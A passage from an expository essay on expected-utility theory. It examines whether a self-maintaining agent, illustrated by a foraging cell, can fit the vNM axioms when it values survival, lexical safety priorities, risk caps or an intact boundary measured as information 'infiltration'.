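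Survival can also enter a utility function indirectly. *A Utility Function Derived from a Survival Game* models a firm that must close if its capital becomes negative and aims to maximize the expected discounted dividends it pays before then. The solution yields a utility function for the firm's risky decisions, in which staying solvent is valuable only because it allows later dividends. *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization* (1992) compares the bankruptcy risk of an agent that maximizes lifetime expected utility with that of an agent "more directly interested in survival". Both agents fit the theorem, which doesn't specify how much weight survival gets.

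### Tossing a coin once or in every period

The linearity of survival probability holds for lotteries over whole histories. It is easy to lose by mixing in the wrong place.

Suppose a cell has two possible habits. With the safe habit it survives each period for certain, so its chance of surviving two periods is 1. With the risky habit it has a 50% chance in each period, and so a 25% chance of surviving both. If the cell tosses a coin once and keeps the resulting habit for both periods, its chance of surviving is

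0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625.

If the cell tosses the coin afresh each period, its chance of surviving each period is 0.75, and its chance of surviving both is 0.75², or 0.5625. The two procedures look the same to someone who watches only one period, but with a single toss, a cell that survives the first period has a two-thirds chance of having the safe habit. This raises its chance of surviving the second period from 0.75 to 5/6, so its chance of surviving both is 0.75 × 5/6, which is 0.625 again.

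Confusing the two coins can make an agent seem to violate independence when it doesn't. A third habit gives the cell a 25% chance of surviving the first period and makes the second perfectly safe. The cell's chance of surviving both periods is 25% with either this habit or the risky one, so a cell that maximizes survival is indifferent between them. If the cell tosses a fresh fair coin every period to choose between the risky habit and the safe one, its chance of surviving both periods is 0.5625, as before. If it chooses between the third habit and the safe one in the same way, its chance is 0.625 in the first period and 1 in the second, so 0.625 overall. The third habit therefore appears better than the risky one when each is mixed equally with the safe habit, even though the two are equally good on their own.

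The violation disappears once we list the histories. Independence concerns a mixture in which a single toss selects one complete lottery or the other. Tossing a fresh coin each period instead selects among four plans: safe twice, safe then risky, risky then safe, and risky twice. Their survival chances are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which average 0.5625. This procedure is also a lottery over histories and gets the right expected utility, but it isn't a mixture of the two habits in the axiom's sense.

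A theorist who applies the theorem to one period at a time may therefore find violations of the axioms that arise from splitting the outcomes into periods. Ranking lotteries over whole histories avoids this, but the ranking must then cover a great many possibilities. A cell that faces two options in each of 20 periods already has more than a million fixed sequences of choices.

### The triviality objection

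Adding detail to the outcomes seems to make any behavior fit the theory. Suppose a cell swims to acid when the alternative is sugar, to sugar when the alternative is plain water, and to plain water when the alternative is acid. This is a preference cycle, which transitivity forbids. But we could count "acid instead of sugar" and "acid instead of plain water" as different outcomes. Doing the same for sugar and plain water gives six outcomes instead of three. Each appears in only one of the three choices, so the cycle is gone.

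Any behavior can be represented as maximizing expected utility by assigning a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent does what it actually does, and 0 to all others. This works even for a cell that swims into acid or a rock that stays where it is. The claim that the theorem can represent self-maintaining agents would be true but useless if it meant only this.

This is an example of Pierre Duhem's problem in the philosophy of science, which Mongin (1988) discusses in *Problèmes de Duhem en théorie de l'utilité espérée*. Scientific hypotheses are tested together, so a failed prediction never refutes a single hypothesis by itself. When an agent appears to violate the independence axiom, we can reject either the axiom or the assumption that we listed the outcomes correctly. If we always reject the list of outcomes, we will never have to give up the axiom.

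For the theory to rule out some behavior again, we have to limit which differences between outcomes count. We might let a cell's outcomes differ in its physical condition, but not in which alternatives it turned down. The cell that swims from acid to sugar to plain water then has cyclic preferences, so no utility function over the permitted outcomes fits them.

Such a limit makes the theory easier to test because it leaves fewer utilities to choose freely. With three outcomes, we can set the utility of the best at 1 and the worst at 0, so only the middle one is free. A few of the cell's choices determine it roughly, and it then implies how the cell ranks every other lottery over those outcomes. Each further outcome adds one more free utility. The relabeled cycle has six outcomes, which leaves four free utilities to account for three choices, so the theory could have fit whatever the cell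 chose among those pairs.

The axioms don't determine where to set the limit, so it is an additional premise, and it may be hard to defend for an arbitrary agent. It seems fairly easy to defend for survival, because an observer can check whether a cell's membrane is intact without watching what the cell chooses, and has biological reasons to expect that it matters. It is harder to justify an outcome such as "5 units that it took after passing up 10", since an observer might add the detail about passing up 10 only to make the cell's choices look consistent.

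### A parallel case in which the axioms return

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) use a larger outcome space to settle a dispute in statistics. A counterfactual utility depends on both what happened and what would have happened under the other available decisions. A physician with such a utility might consider it worse to kill a patient with an experimental drug than to withhold the drug from a patient it would have saved. We can't express this preference if outcomes record only whether each patient lived.

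Gelman and Mikhaeil had objected that such utilities lead to nonsense. In their example, a person chooses between two games of Russian roulette, with a 1/6 and a 1/7 chance of death. Their counterfactual utility gives 1 point for surviving the first game when the second would have been fatal, and half a point for surviving the second when the first would have been fatal. If the results of the two games are independent, choosing the first scores 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 on average, and choosing the second scores half of 6/7 × 1/6, or 3/42. The more dangerous game therefore has the higher expected utility, and they concluded that such utilities violate the vNM axioms.

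Koch and colleagues reply that this depends on what the lotteries range over. They define an outcome to include the decision, the result that each possible decision would have had, and background facts about the person. It follows directly from the ordinary theorem that a ranking by expected counterfactual utility satisfies all four axioms on this larger space. Violations can appear when this ranking is translated back into a ranking of realized results. For example, transitivity can fail if the comparison of two results depends on which options were available.

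They also think the ranking in the roulette example is less absurd in other settings. For example, suppose the choice is a judge's, between releasing an arrested person and imposing cash bail, with the same numbers and with "survival" meaning not being arrested again before trial. Bail then prevents a new arrest for about 14% of people and causes one for about 12%. A judge who thinks harm the state causes is worse than harm it fails to prevent might reasonably prefer release.

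The Allais paradox gets the same treatment. In one version, most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair with each option mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so independence requires the same preference in both. On the larger space there are several kinds of "nothing", since getting nothing when the other option would have paid $3,000 differs from getting nothing when neither would have paid. The two options in the second pair no longer share a common third lottery, and independence doesn't apply. Koch and colleagues show that the usual choices fit a regret formula,

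y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − y′)),

where y is what the person gets, y′ is what the other option would have paid, and λ is at least 0.003.

Koch and colleagues also state what would undo this move, which looks like exactly the kind the triviality objection condemns. They add a fifth axiom, "irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes", which applies to two lotteries in which the decision and the background facts are the same and certain. If the realized results have the same probabilities in both, the agent must be indifferent between the lotteries, whatever would have happened otherwise. A ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly when a standard utility function represents it. A weaker axiom lets counterfactual results matter but not how they are correlated. The limit on which differences count is therefore an explicit condition that one can accept, weaken or reject, and whether regret is a legitimate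 reason for choosing stays a separate question from whether the agent is consistent.

Gelman and Mikhaeil had proposed a repair in which the utility function takes each decision's average result, such as its probability of survival, in place of the result itself. Koch and colleagues also prove that rankings of this kind can violate independence even on the larger outcome space, because a probability of survival is a property of the lottery, however detailed the individual outcomes are. The method that fits any behavior starts from a record of what an agent did and lets the theorist choose the outcomes afterwards. If someone fixes the outcomes beforehand and the ranking covers every lottery over them, the ranking can still break the axioms, as a preference for low infiltration might.

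Counting survival as part of the outcome stretches the definition of an outcome less than counting regret does. Whether a cell died is part of what actually happened, whereas regret over a patient's treatment depends on what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment, which nobody can observe.

### When a prize is worth less to a damaged agent

Every lottery so far has had given probabilities. Leonard Savage's 1954 version of expected-utility theory doesn't start with them. In his framework, an act assigns a consequence to each state, and a state is one way the things the agent is uncertain about could turn out. If an agent's ranking of acts meets Savage's axioms, we can derive from it both a utility function and a set of probabilities, which he took to be the agent's beliefs.

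The method uses bets to infer beliefs. If someone would rather win $100 if it rains than if it snows, we infer that they consider rain more likely. The inference is sound only if the prize is worth the same to them in both events, and Savage's axioms require the ranking of prizes to be the same in every state. Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory*, illustrate the difficulty with someone in a freezing place who prefers a fur coat to a short-sleeved shirt, but would prefer the shirt if the temperature soared.

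Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage, which Karni and colleagues summarize. A man loves his wife, who is ill and needs a dangerous operation. He believes she has an even chance of surviving it. He can bet $100 on her survival or on the toss of a fair coin. He may well bet on her survival, because $100 would be "somehow worthless" to him if she died. Savage's method would then imply that he thinks she is more likely to live than to die, which is false. Aumann's explanation was that nothing in the situation counts as a consequence in Savage's sense, which is something whose value doesn't depend on the state.

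For a self-maintaining agent, this problem arises with every prize, since food is of little use to a cell whose membrane is failing. Suppose a cell's membrane has a 0.8 probability of holding and a 0.2 probability of being damaged, and nothing the cell does now can change these odds. A damaged cell gets half as much utility from each unit of food as an intact one. A second cell, by comparison, has probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9, and gets the same utility from food in both states.

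| Bet | First cell: 0.8 and 0.2, food worth half when damaged | Second cell: 8/9 and 1/9, food worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| 9 units if the membrane holds | 7.2 | 8 |
| 9 units if it is damaged | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 unit in either case | 0.9 | 1 |

Every number in the last column is 10/9 of the number beside it, and the same ratio holds for any other bet paid in food, so the cells rank all such bets identically. An expected-utility representation exists, but we can't use it to tell whether a cell has a fairly fragile membrane, or has a sturdier one and digests just as well when damaged.

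By a general rule that Karni and colleagues give, the ranking of acts stays the same if one multiplies the probability of each state by any positive number c(s), rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and divides the utilities in that state by c(s). In the example, c is 1 for the state in which the membrane holds and 0.5 for the other. Savage's probabilities are unique only because he assumed that utility doesn't vary with the state, and the agent's choices don't establish that assumption.

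Death is the extreme case. If food is worth nothing to a dead cell, the cell's choices among food bets are the same whether its death is likely or impossible. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) distinguishes two reasons an agent might ignore a state: it may consider the state impossible, or it may be indifferent between all the prizes available in it. Choices among bets alone can't show which reason applies. They also can't show how bad death is, because adding a constant to all the utilities in one state changes the expected utility of every act by the same amount, as long as the acts don't affect the probability of that state.

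### What restores a unique set of beliefs

Karni and Schmeidler's 1980 paper supplies the missing information by having the agent rank "prize-state lotteries" as well as acts. These lotteries give stated probabilities to combinations of a prize and a state. Their example is a football fan who can watch a game in an open stadium or on television. Before hearing the forecast, the fan can say which would be better if it gave a 15% chance of rain. The stated probability replaces the fan's own beliefs about rain, so the answer reveals only how much the fan likes each combination.

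Both rankings satisfy the vNM axioms, and a consistency axiom connects them. Roughly, if two prize-state lotteries differ only in what happens in one state, the agent must rank them the same way as the corresponding acts. The exact statement excludes states that the agent considers impossible. In every other state, the values implicit in the agent's bets therefore equal the utilities from the second ranking times a positive number, plus a constant. These multipliers, rescaled to sum to one, are the agent's probabilities.

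Suppose that when the odds of damage are stated to be even, the first cell is indifferent between 8 units of food received only if it is damaged and 4 units received only if its membrane holds. Food must then be worth half as much to the cell when it is damaged. In its ordinary bets, the cell is indifferent between 8 units received if it is damaged and 1 unit received if its membrane holds, so it gives the intact state 8 times the weight of the damaged state. The difference in the value of food accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of four must come from the probabilities, which are therefore 0.8 for the membrane holding and 0.2 for damage. Under even odds, the second cell would value equal amounts of food equally in both states, so this question distinguishes the two cells. According to the theorem, the probabilities are unique if in every state the agent strictly prefers some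 prize to another. A state of death in which all prizes are equally useless fails this condition, so its probability can remain undetermined.

It matters whether the second ranking covers one set of stated odds or all possible odds. In a model published in 1983, Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind used only prize-state lotteries with one fixed set of probabilities for the states. The model gives a unique answer once someone has chosen those probabilities, but Karni and colleagues observe that the beliefs it attributes to the agent depend on that arbitrary choice. The agent might value the prizes differently under other odds. In the 1980 version, which appeared in a journal only in 2016, the agent ranks prize-state lotteries with all possible odds, and a single utility function must fit them all.

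That requires comparisons between options that, Karni and Schmeidler concede, are hard to imagine anyone actually facing. The fan has to rank sitting in the stadium in the rain against sitting at home in sunshine, although nobody can choose the weather. Kenneth Arrow had avoided the problem by assuming objective probabilities, and claimed that observation could not separate tastes from beliefs when preferences depend on the state. Peter Fishburn had proposed different axioms, but they ruled out any pair of mutually exclusive events in which every consequence under one is better than every consequence under the other. Life and death are a counterexample, and Karni and Schmeidler rejected the condition because it cannot handle life insurance.

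They defend the second ranking by pointing out that people sometimes change the odds of a state by their own choices. A traveler who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes the probability distribution of their own lifetime, and so reveals a preference between lotteries with different chances of death. The cell reveals the same kind of preference when it chooses between its two feeding sites. If visiting the rich site carries a known 0.5% risk of rupture, and the cell is exactly indifferent between the two sites, we can infer that L is 990 on the food scale. We could not have learned this from a bet on whether its membrane will rupture, because such a bet doesn't change the chance of rupture.

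## Boundaries that may never be traded: the continuity axiom

We can infer that L is 990 because the cell is indifferent between its two feeding sites when the risk of rupture is 0.5%. A cell that would never trade its membrane for food has no such point of indifference. It would refuse the rich site at a risk of one in a trillion, even if the site held a thousand times as much food, and would go there only if the risk were zero.

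This ranking violates continuity. The cell ranks 10 units of food above 5, and 5 units above rupture, so continuity requires some mixture of 10 units and rupture to be exactly as good as 5 units. No such mixture exists, because the cell ranks any mixture with a chance of rupture below 5 units, and a mixture with no chance of rupture is just 10 units, which the cell ranks above 5.

No finite L produces this behavior, because a cell with penalty L switches sites once the risk of rupture falls below 5/(10 + L). An infinite L doesn't work either, because any positive probability of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith (2025) describes a doctor choosing among three drugs for a patient who will die without treatment. The drugs have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of causing a fatal reaction. If death has infinite disutility, all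 three have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the doctor has no reason to pick the safest.

An infinite penalty also breaks independence. The cell prefers 10 units to rupture, so independence requires it to prefer an even chance of the two to certain rupture, but both have an expected utility of minus infinity. One solution is to take utilities from a larger number system, in which half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* describes this option and another, which gives each outcome an ordered list of numbers.

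### Utility as an ordered list

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent can violate continuity and still have an expected-utility representation of this second kind. As Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman state his theorem in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if some function assigns each outcome a vector (a list of numbers) so that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected vectors in lexicographic order. This means comparing the first numbers, then the second numbers only if the first are exactly equal, and so on. The ordinary theorem is the case in which each list has one number.

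For the cell that never trades its membrane, we can give rupture the utility (−1, 0), 5 units of food (0, 5) and 10 units (0, 10). Averaging each number separately gives (0, 5) for the safe site and (−0.005, 9.95) for the rich site. The safe site ranks higher because its first number is larger. Even if the risk of rupture is one in a billion, the rich site's first number is below zero, so the safe site still ranks higher.

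The utilities are less fixed than in the ordinary theorem. We can rescale each position and add constants, as before, but we can also add any multiple of the first number to the second. Rupture could therefore be (−1, −1,000,000) or (−1, 500) without changing the ranking of any lottery. This cell would not switch sites at any odds, so the value of rupture in units of food is arbitrary.

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many numbers an agent needs, but for a finite list of n outcomes, n − 1 are always enough, and a particular ranking may need fewer. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* gives a simpler derivation that explains the hierarchy by sorting the gaps between better and worse lotteries into classes. For the cell, the gap between 5 and 10 units belongs to a lower class than the gap between 5 units and rupture, because no amount of the first makes up for any fraction of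 the second.

### A lifetime of choices

Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to Markov decision processes, a standard model of repeated choice in which the present state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Shakerinava and colleagues attach an event, such as "eats 5 units", to each step instead of the usual numerical reward, and derive the rewards from the agent's ranking of lotteries over whole sequences of events.

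They keep completeness, transitivity and independence, and add an axiom called memorylessness. For any event e, putting e in front of two lotteries over future sequences must either leave their ranking unchanged or make the agent indifferent between all futures. Events of the second kind are terminal, as death is. The axiom excludes a cell that wants food only if it hasn't just eaten. A ranking that satisfies all four axioms has a utility of the form

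u(e, then τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where τ is the rest of the sequence, r(e) is a vector of rewards for the event, and Γ(e) is a matrix that sets how much the future counts after it.

Two numbers are needed when one outcome satisfies a further axiom, "Safety First": any lottery with a positive chance of that outcome is worse than every lottery without it. If the agent also obeys continuity among the safe lotteries and isn't indifferent between all of them, two numbers suffice. The first is the probability of staying safe, minus one. The second, for a nonterminal event, is

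u₂(e, then τ) = (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ),

where 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe and γ(e) is a positive discount. Suppose a cell eats 5 units and then faces a 10% risk of rupture, with no more food either way. Its utility is (−0.1, 4.5), because the meal counts only in the 90% of cases in which the cell doesn't rupture.

All ruptures are equally bad in this model, whether they come at the second step or the thousandth. A mortal cell would therefore be indifferent between all its options, because every available life eventually ends in rupture and so has utility (−1, 0). To avoid this, the model must count survival to a certain date as success, as Karni and Schmeidler's model did.

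A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An ordinary Markov decision process has a fixed policy, with no randomness, that is best from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that lexicographic problems have this property too, and conclude that it doesn't depend on continuity. But their proof assumes that every event discounts the future in every position of the list, and in the Safety First model nothing discounts the probability of safety. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover the case that motivated it. If there is a fixed last step, one can still find the best choice at each step without the theorem, by working backward from the end.

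Constrained problems, which maximize one quantity subject to a limit on another, lack this property. Suppose the cell maximizes food but may run a total risk of rupture of at most 0.25%. It can't go straight to the rich site, where the risk is 0.5%, but it can do better by picking one of the two sites at random, with equal probability. Its total risk is then exactly 0.25%, and it gets about 7.5 units of food on average instead of 5.

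The best policy can also depend on where the cell started. With a 0.5% limit on the risk of rupture, a cell that starts beside the two sites can go straight to the rich one. A cell that first has to cross a current with a 0.3% risk of rupture has only about 0.2% left, so it can't go to the rich site, even though it faces the same two sites. A lexicographic cell picks the safe site in both cases. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to the independence axiom, which lexicographic rankings satisfy and constrained ones violate.

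### When food never counts

In one of Shakerinava and colleagues' examples, an agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route, but takes the reward when it starts from a square where both routes are equally safe. Exact ties like this are easy to arrange in a diagram with only a few dangerous squares, but they hardly ever occur in a pond. Swimming one body length farther for a meal changes the odds of meeting acid, a predator or a sharp grain of sand, perhaps by one part in a trillion. An agent that always puts safety first would choose based on that difference alone, regardless of the food.

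*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) raises this objection against moral theories that give one kind of reason absolute priority. Almost any act has some chance of breaking a promise one has forgotten, so if no risk of breaking a promise is acceptable, almost every act is wrong. If the priority applies only when the violation is certain, it almost never applies. In Smith's example, a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend has a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone. If lives take lexical priority over headaches, the friend has to put up with the headache.

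The only difference between a lexicographic cell and a cell that ranks options by probability of survival alone is that the lexicographic cell uses food to break exact ties. If there are almost no exact ties, the two cells make almost the same choices. The ranking by survival alone satisfies all four axioms, so a theorist can restore the ordinary theorem by dropping food from the ranking. The simpler model would mispredict only choices between exactly tied options, which the cell may never face.

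A cell that treats undetectable differences in risk, such as one in a trillion, as ties can have cyclic preferences, which violate transitivity. Suppose the cell ignores differences in risk of less than 1 percentage point, and three sites offer 5, 6 and 7 units of food with risks of 0%, 0.6% and 1.2%. The cell prefers the second site to the first and the third to the second, because each has more food and about the same risk. But it prefers the first to the third, because a difference of 1.2 percentage points is large enough to notice.

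### A cap on risk

A more common repair is a fixed cap on risk. The cell ignores risks up to, say, 1% and takes as much food as it can get within that limit. It ranks any option over the cap below every option within it. The cell then picks the rich site over the safe one, since the rich site's risk is only 0.5%.

Suppose there is a third site with a 2% risk of rupture, and a fair coin decides whether the cell goes there or to the site it has chosen. If it has chosen the rich site, its overall risk is half of 0.5% plus half of 2%, or 1.25%, which exceeds the cap. If it has chosen the safe site, its overall risk is 1%, which is within the cap. The cell therefore prefers the mixture with the safe site, even though it prefers the rich site when there is no coin flip. Both mixtures contain the same half chance of the third site, so this reversal violates independence.

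The reversal makes the cell's plans unstable too. If the cell has to commit before the coin lands, it plans to visit the safe site. If the coin toss then means it doesn't have to visit the third site, the 2% risk is gone, and the cell prefers the rich site.

The cap doesn't restore continuity either. A mixture of 10 units of food and rupture is worth at least 9.9 units if the risk of rupture is at most 1%, and it ranks below everything the cap allows if the risk is higher, so no mixture is exactly as good as 5 units.

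Huemer raises another problem, which is that small risks add up. Suppose two foraging trips each carry a 0.6% risk, and the food makes each worthwhile whether or not the cell makes the other. Each trip is under the cap, but together they carry a risk of about 1.2%, which is over it. Forbidding the pair violates Huemer's principle that "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If the cap applies to the whole series of acts instead, even very cautious policies eventually exceed it. A cell that runs a risk of one in 100,000 on each trip reaches a 1% lifetime cap after about 1,000 trips and has to stop feeding. Huemer makes the same point about courts, arguing that however high the standard of proof, a system that tries millions of people will almost certainly punish someone innocent.

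A related proposal leaves very small risks out of the calculation. Smith credits the idea to Chad Lee-Stronach, whose *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. In Smith's version, one discards every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities, and compares the expected vectors. If the probability of a fatal accident is below the threshold, one ignores it, and the drive to the pharmacy becomes permissible.

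Smith points out that the result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. If ten pills in a large pile are poisonous, the chance of taking any particular one of them may fall below the threshold even though the chance of taking one of the ten doesn't. Similarly, if a cell's membrane has 1,000 patches, each with a 0.0005% chance of tearing, a threshold of 0.001% excludes the risk to every patch and therefore the whole 0.5% risk. Smith's solution is to judge whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how improbable. The difficulty is then to decide what is normal for a membrane.

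### Sensitivity to rare catastrophes

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky also rejects a form of continuity, but doesn't give survival absolute priority. She rejects monotone continuity, an axiom used by Kenneth Arrow. Roughly, if one act is better than another, changing what happens in a sufficiently improbable event must not reverse their order. In an example from Arrow that Chichilnisky (2009) discusses in *The topology of fear*, if one cent is better than nothing, one cent with a small enough chance of death must also be better than nothing. Arrow admitted that this may sound outrageous "at first blush".

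In *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (2000), Chichilnisky proves that expected utility behaves this way whenever utilities are bounded. Suppose utilities run from −990 to 10 and one lottery beats another by 1 unit. Changing the results in an event of probability ε moves each expected utility by at most 1,000ε. If ε is below 0.0005, the two changes together are less than 1 unit and can't reverse the order. Chichilnisky calls this insensitivity to rare events. The term is stronger than the result, because the threshold depends on the pair of lotteries. A cell with L = 990 still responds to any given risk of rupture, however small, when the difference in food is small enough.

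Chichilnisky describes a lottery by the utility f(x) it gives in each of infinitely many states x, and requires three things of a ranking:

- It is linear in these utilities and continuous, where two lotteries count as close only if their utilities are close in practically every state.
- It is sensitive to rare events, so for some pairs of lotteries, changes in arbitrarily improbable events can reverse the order.
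- It is sensitive to frequent events, so rare events don't decide everything.

Rankings that meet these requirements have the form

W(f) = λ∫f(x)φ₁(x)dx + (1 − λ)⟨f, φ₂⟩,

with λ strictly between 0 and 1. The first term is an ordinary expected utility with probability density φ₁. In the second, φ₂ is a "purely finitely additive measure", which puts all its weight on events at the far end of the range of states, however improbable they are. For lotteries whose utility settles down to a limit as x grows, the second term can simply be that limit.

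In a simple example, states 1, 2, 3 and so on have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A feeding site gives 10 units of food in the first n states and rupture, at −990, in all later ones. The risk of rupture is 1/2ⁿ, so expected utility is close to 10 for large n, but the limit is −990 for every n. With λ = 0.5, W is always below −490, so the cell prefers a certain 5 units to the feeding site, however small the risk. With λ = 0.999, W is about 9 for large n, and the cell accepts the risk. Chichilnisky regards this as an advantage, since whether someone accepts a tiny risk of death should depend on what else is at stake.

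The formula still doesn't describe a cell that never trades its membrane. Suppose a separate chance device gives the cell a 99.9% chance of 10 units in every state and a 0.1% chance of rupture in every state. Because W is linear, it averages the two results, which gives 9, and the cell accepts even with λ = 0.5. The cell therefore accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk from the device, although it refuses a one-in-a-trillion risk when the danger lies in the far states. Chichilnisky treats von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition as a version of monotone continuity, but here only monotone continuity fails. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition holds because, when a single linear number ranks the options, some mixture of the best and worst always matches the middle one.

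When no event is rarer than some fixed probability, Chichilnisky's axioms are consistent with ordinary expected utility. *Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) also describes a simpler criterion for finite choices, similar to a weighted average of a lottery's expected utility and its worst possible result. This criterion fails the same test as the risk cap. If expected utility has a weight of 0.9 and L is 100, the rich site scores −1.5 and the safe one 5. The ranking reverses when each is mixed half-and-half with a site that offers 10 units at a 2% risk, with the rich mixture scoring −2.2 and the safe one −4.2. Both mixtures can end in rupture, so they carry the same worst-case penalty, and the rich mixture scores higher because it offers more food.

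### One pill in a billion

Chanel and Chichilnisky tested how people choose when death is possible. In February 1998 they emailed members of a research center in quantitative economics and asked them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them lethal. Anyone who swallowed a pill and survived would receive €152,450 tax-free. Of the 64 people who answered, 33 refused to take a pill. In January 2009 they asked 120 people the same question, 57 of them from the first group, and 77 refused.

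According to expected-utility theory, each refusal implies that the person values their life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's total output in 1998. Most estimates of the value of a life from other research fall between $1.7 million and $7 million. It is unlikely that people refused because they misunderstood probability, since 84% of the group had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics.

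Of the 57 people who answered twice, 12 switched from accepting to refusing and three switched the other way. Nine of these 15 had had children in between. Chanel and Chichilnisky take this to suggest that the value people put on their lives depends on more than the money and the probability. An expected-utility theorist could agree, since becoming a parent may change a person's utility function.

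The results are weak evidence that people have a boundary they never trade. The choice was hypothetical, and the question offered only one probability and one prize, so it couldn't distinguish an enormous finite penalty from an absolute refusal. Three participants said the amount wasn't big enough, and another would have accepted if close to absolute poverty, so these four do seem to have a price. Chanel and Chichilnisky think it plausible that those who refused focused on the frightening event and disregarded its probability. In that case, their answers may not reflect a stable ranking of risks.

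### The small risks people accept

One of the three who switched to accepting said they took much bigger risks for smaller rewards in everyday life. The main defense of continuity is also that people regularly accept small risks of death for modest benefits. Arrow's example sounds outrageous because it puts a cent next to death. Using an official American figure of $5.5 million per death prevented, Chanel and Chichilnisky calculate that an extra three cents would justify a risk of about one in 180 million. Smith's drive to the pharmacy is a similar trade, and he expects many people would make it willingly while knowing, at some level, that it could kill someone.

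Some accepted risks don't support continuity, because taking them can improve the chance of survival. A cell that cares only about survival will still visit a dangerous site if the food there improves its chances overall, and a person may drive to work partly to pay for food and medicine. The painkillers are better evidence because they don't prolong anyone's life. Even so, someone who drives every day and refuses the pill may just not think about the risk of driving. Everyday behavior is therefore clearer evidence that people act as though avoiding death has finite value than that they would endorse valuing it that way.

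Larry Temkin argued in 2001 that anyone who accepts a risk of a small loss for a chance of a small gain must, given some other plausible conditions, also accept a risk of a huge loss. In *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005), Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find a flaw in his argument but show that a better proof is possible. That proof assumes that the ranking is transitive and that replacing any part of a lottery with something equally good doesn't change the lottery's value.

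Such a chain can work like this for the cell. Suppose it is indifferent between 5 units of food for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of 10 units and a 10% chance of a small leak. Suppose it is also indifferent between the small leak and a gamble with a 90% chance of 5 units and a 10% chance of rupture. Replacing the leak with the second gamble gives a 90% chance of 10 units, a 9% chance of 5 units and a 1% chance of rupture. The cell must consider this as good as 5 units for certain, so it accepts a 1% risk of rupture for a 90% chance of more food.

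Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think it is harder to say what follows from their proof. One can accept the conclusion or reject one of the trades that led to it. A lexicographic cell rejects the first trade if a small leak makes rupture even slightly more likely, since no amount of food then makes up for the leak. To rank its membrane above any amount of food, the cell also has to refuse every scratch that might weaken the membrane, unless the food improves its chances of survival by at least as much.

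## Preferring an intact boundary: the conflict with independence

A cell might also care about its boundary in general, not just about specific events such as a leak or a rupture. It would then want as little influence as possible to pass through its membrane except by way of perception. Critch's formula measures this influence, called infiltration. Could a cell that ranks lotteries over histories by their infiltration, preferring less, be an expected-utility maximizer?

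An expected-utility maximizer could not prefer an intact boundary for its own sake. Neither Critch nor his commentators give the derivation that follows, but it needs only his formula and the vNM axioms. Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, describes the preferences of an expected-utility maximizer as "linear in the probabilities". Infiltration is a property of the whole distribution over histories and is not linear in the probabilities.

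### Two mixtures that break the axiom

This example covers a single time step. The cell's present inner state, action and perceptions, and its next action, are the same in every lottery, so infiltration is the mutual information between the water, which is plain (0) or acidic (1), and the cell's next inner state, which is also 0 or 1.

| Lottery | Water | Next inner state | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
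| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Even mixture of these two | Fair coin | Same as the water | 1 bit |
| Copying | Fair coin | Same as the water | 1 bit |
| Inverting | Fair coin | Opposite of the water | 1 bit |
| Even mixture of these two | Fair coin | A separate fair coin | 0 bits |

The lotteries "always 0" and "always 1" both have zero infiltration because their outcomes are certain, so the cell is indifferent between them. Independence requires that swapping one for the other inside a mixture make no difference to the cell. An even mixture of "always 0" with itself is still "always 0", with zero bits of infiltration. Replacing one half with "always 1" raises infiltration to 1 bit, so the cell ranks the new mixture lower, which violates independence.

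Copying and inverting also tie, at 1 bit of infiltration each. An even mixture of copying with itself still has 1 bit. But if we replace one half with inverting, the inner state matches the water half the time, as it would by chance, and infiltration falls to zero. The cell therefore prefers this mixture to either copying or inverting alone.

Both cases follow from a general result in information theory. A channel is a rule that gives the probability of each inner state for each kind of water. Mixing different inputs to the same channel never lowers the mutual information below the average of the parts, whereas mixing different channels with the same input never raises it above the average. The leaky membrane with an 11% error rate is a mixture of two channels, 89% copying and 11% inverting. This is why it had only half a bit of infiltration, although copying and inverting each have a whole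 bit.

Rescaling infiltration doesn't help, because a cell that minimizes its square ranks all lotteries the same way as a cell that minimizes infiltration itself. Giving the cell other concerns doesn't help either. If it maximizes expected food minus a penalty for each bit of infiltration, its preferences still violate independence in both cases when every lottery gives the same amount of food, however small the penalty.

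The infiltration ranking also violates betweenness, a weaker axiom than independence. Betweenness requires only that a mixture of two equally good lotteries be as good as either, but some such mixtures rank above both lotteries and others rank below both. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that defends agents who violate independence, describes several theories built on weaker conditions, including betweenness.

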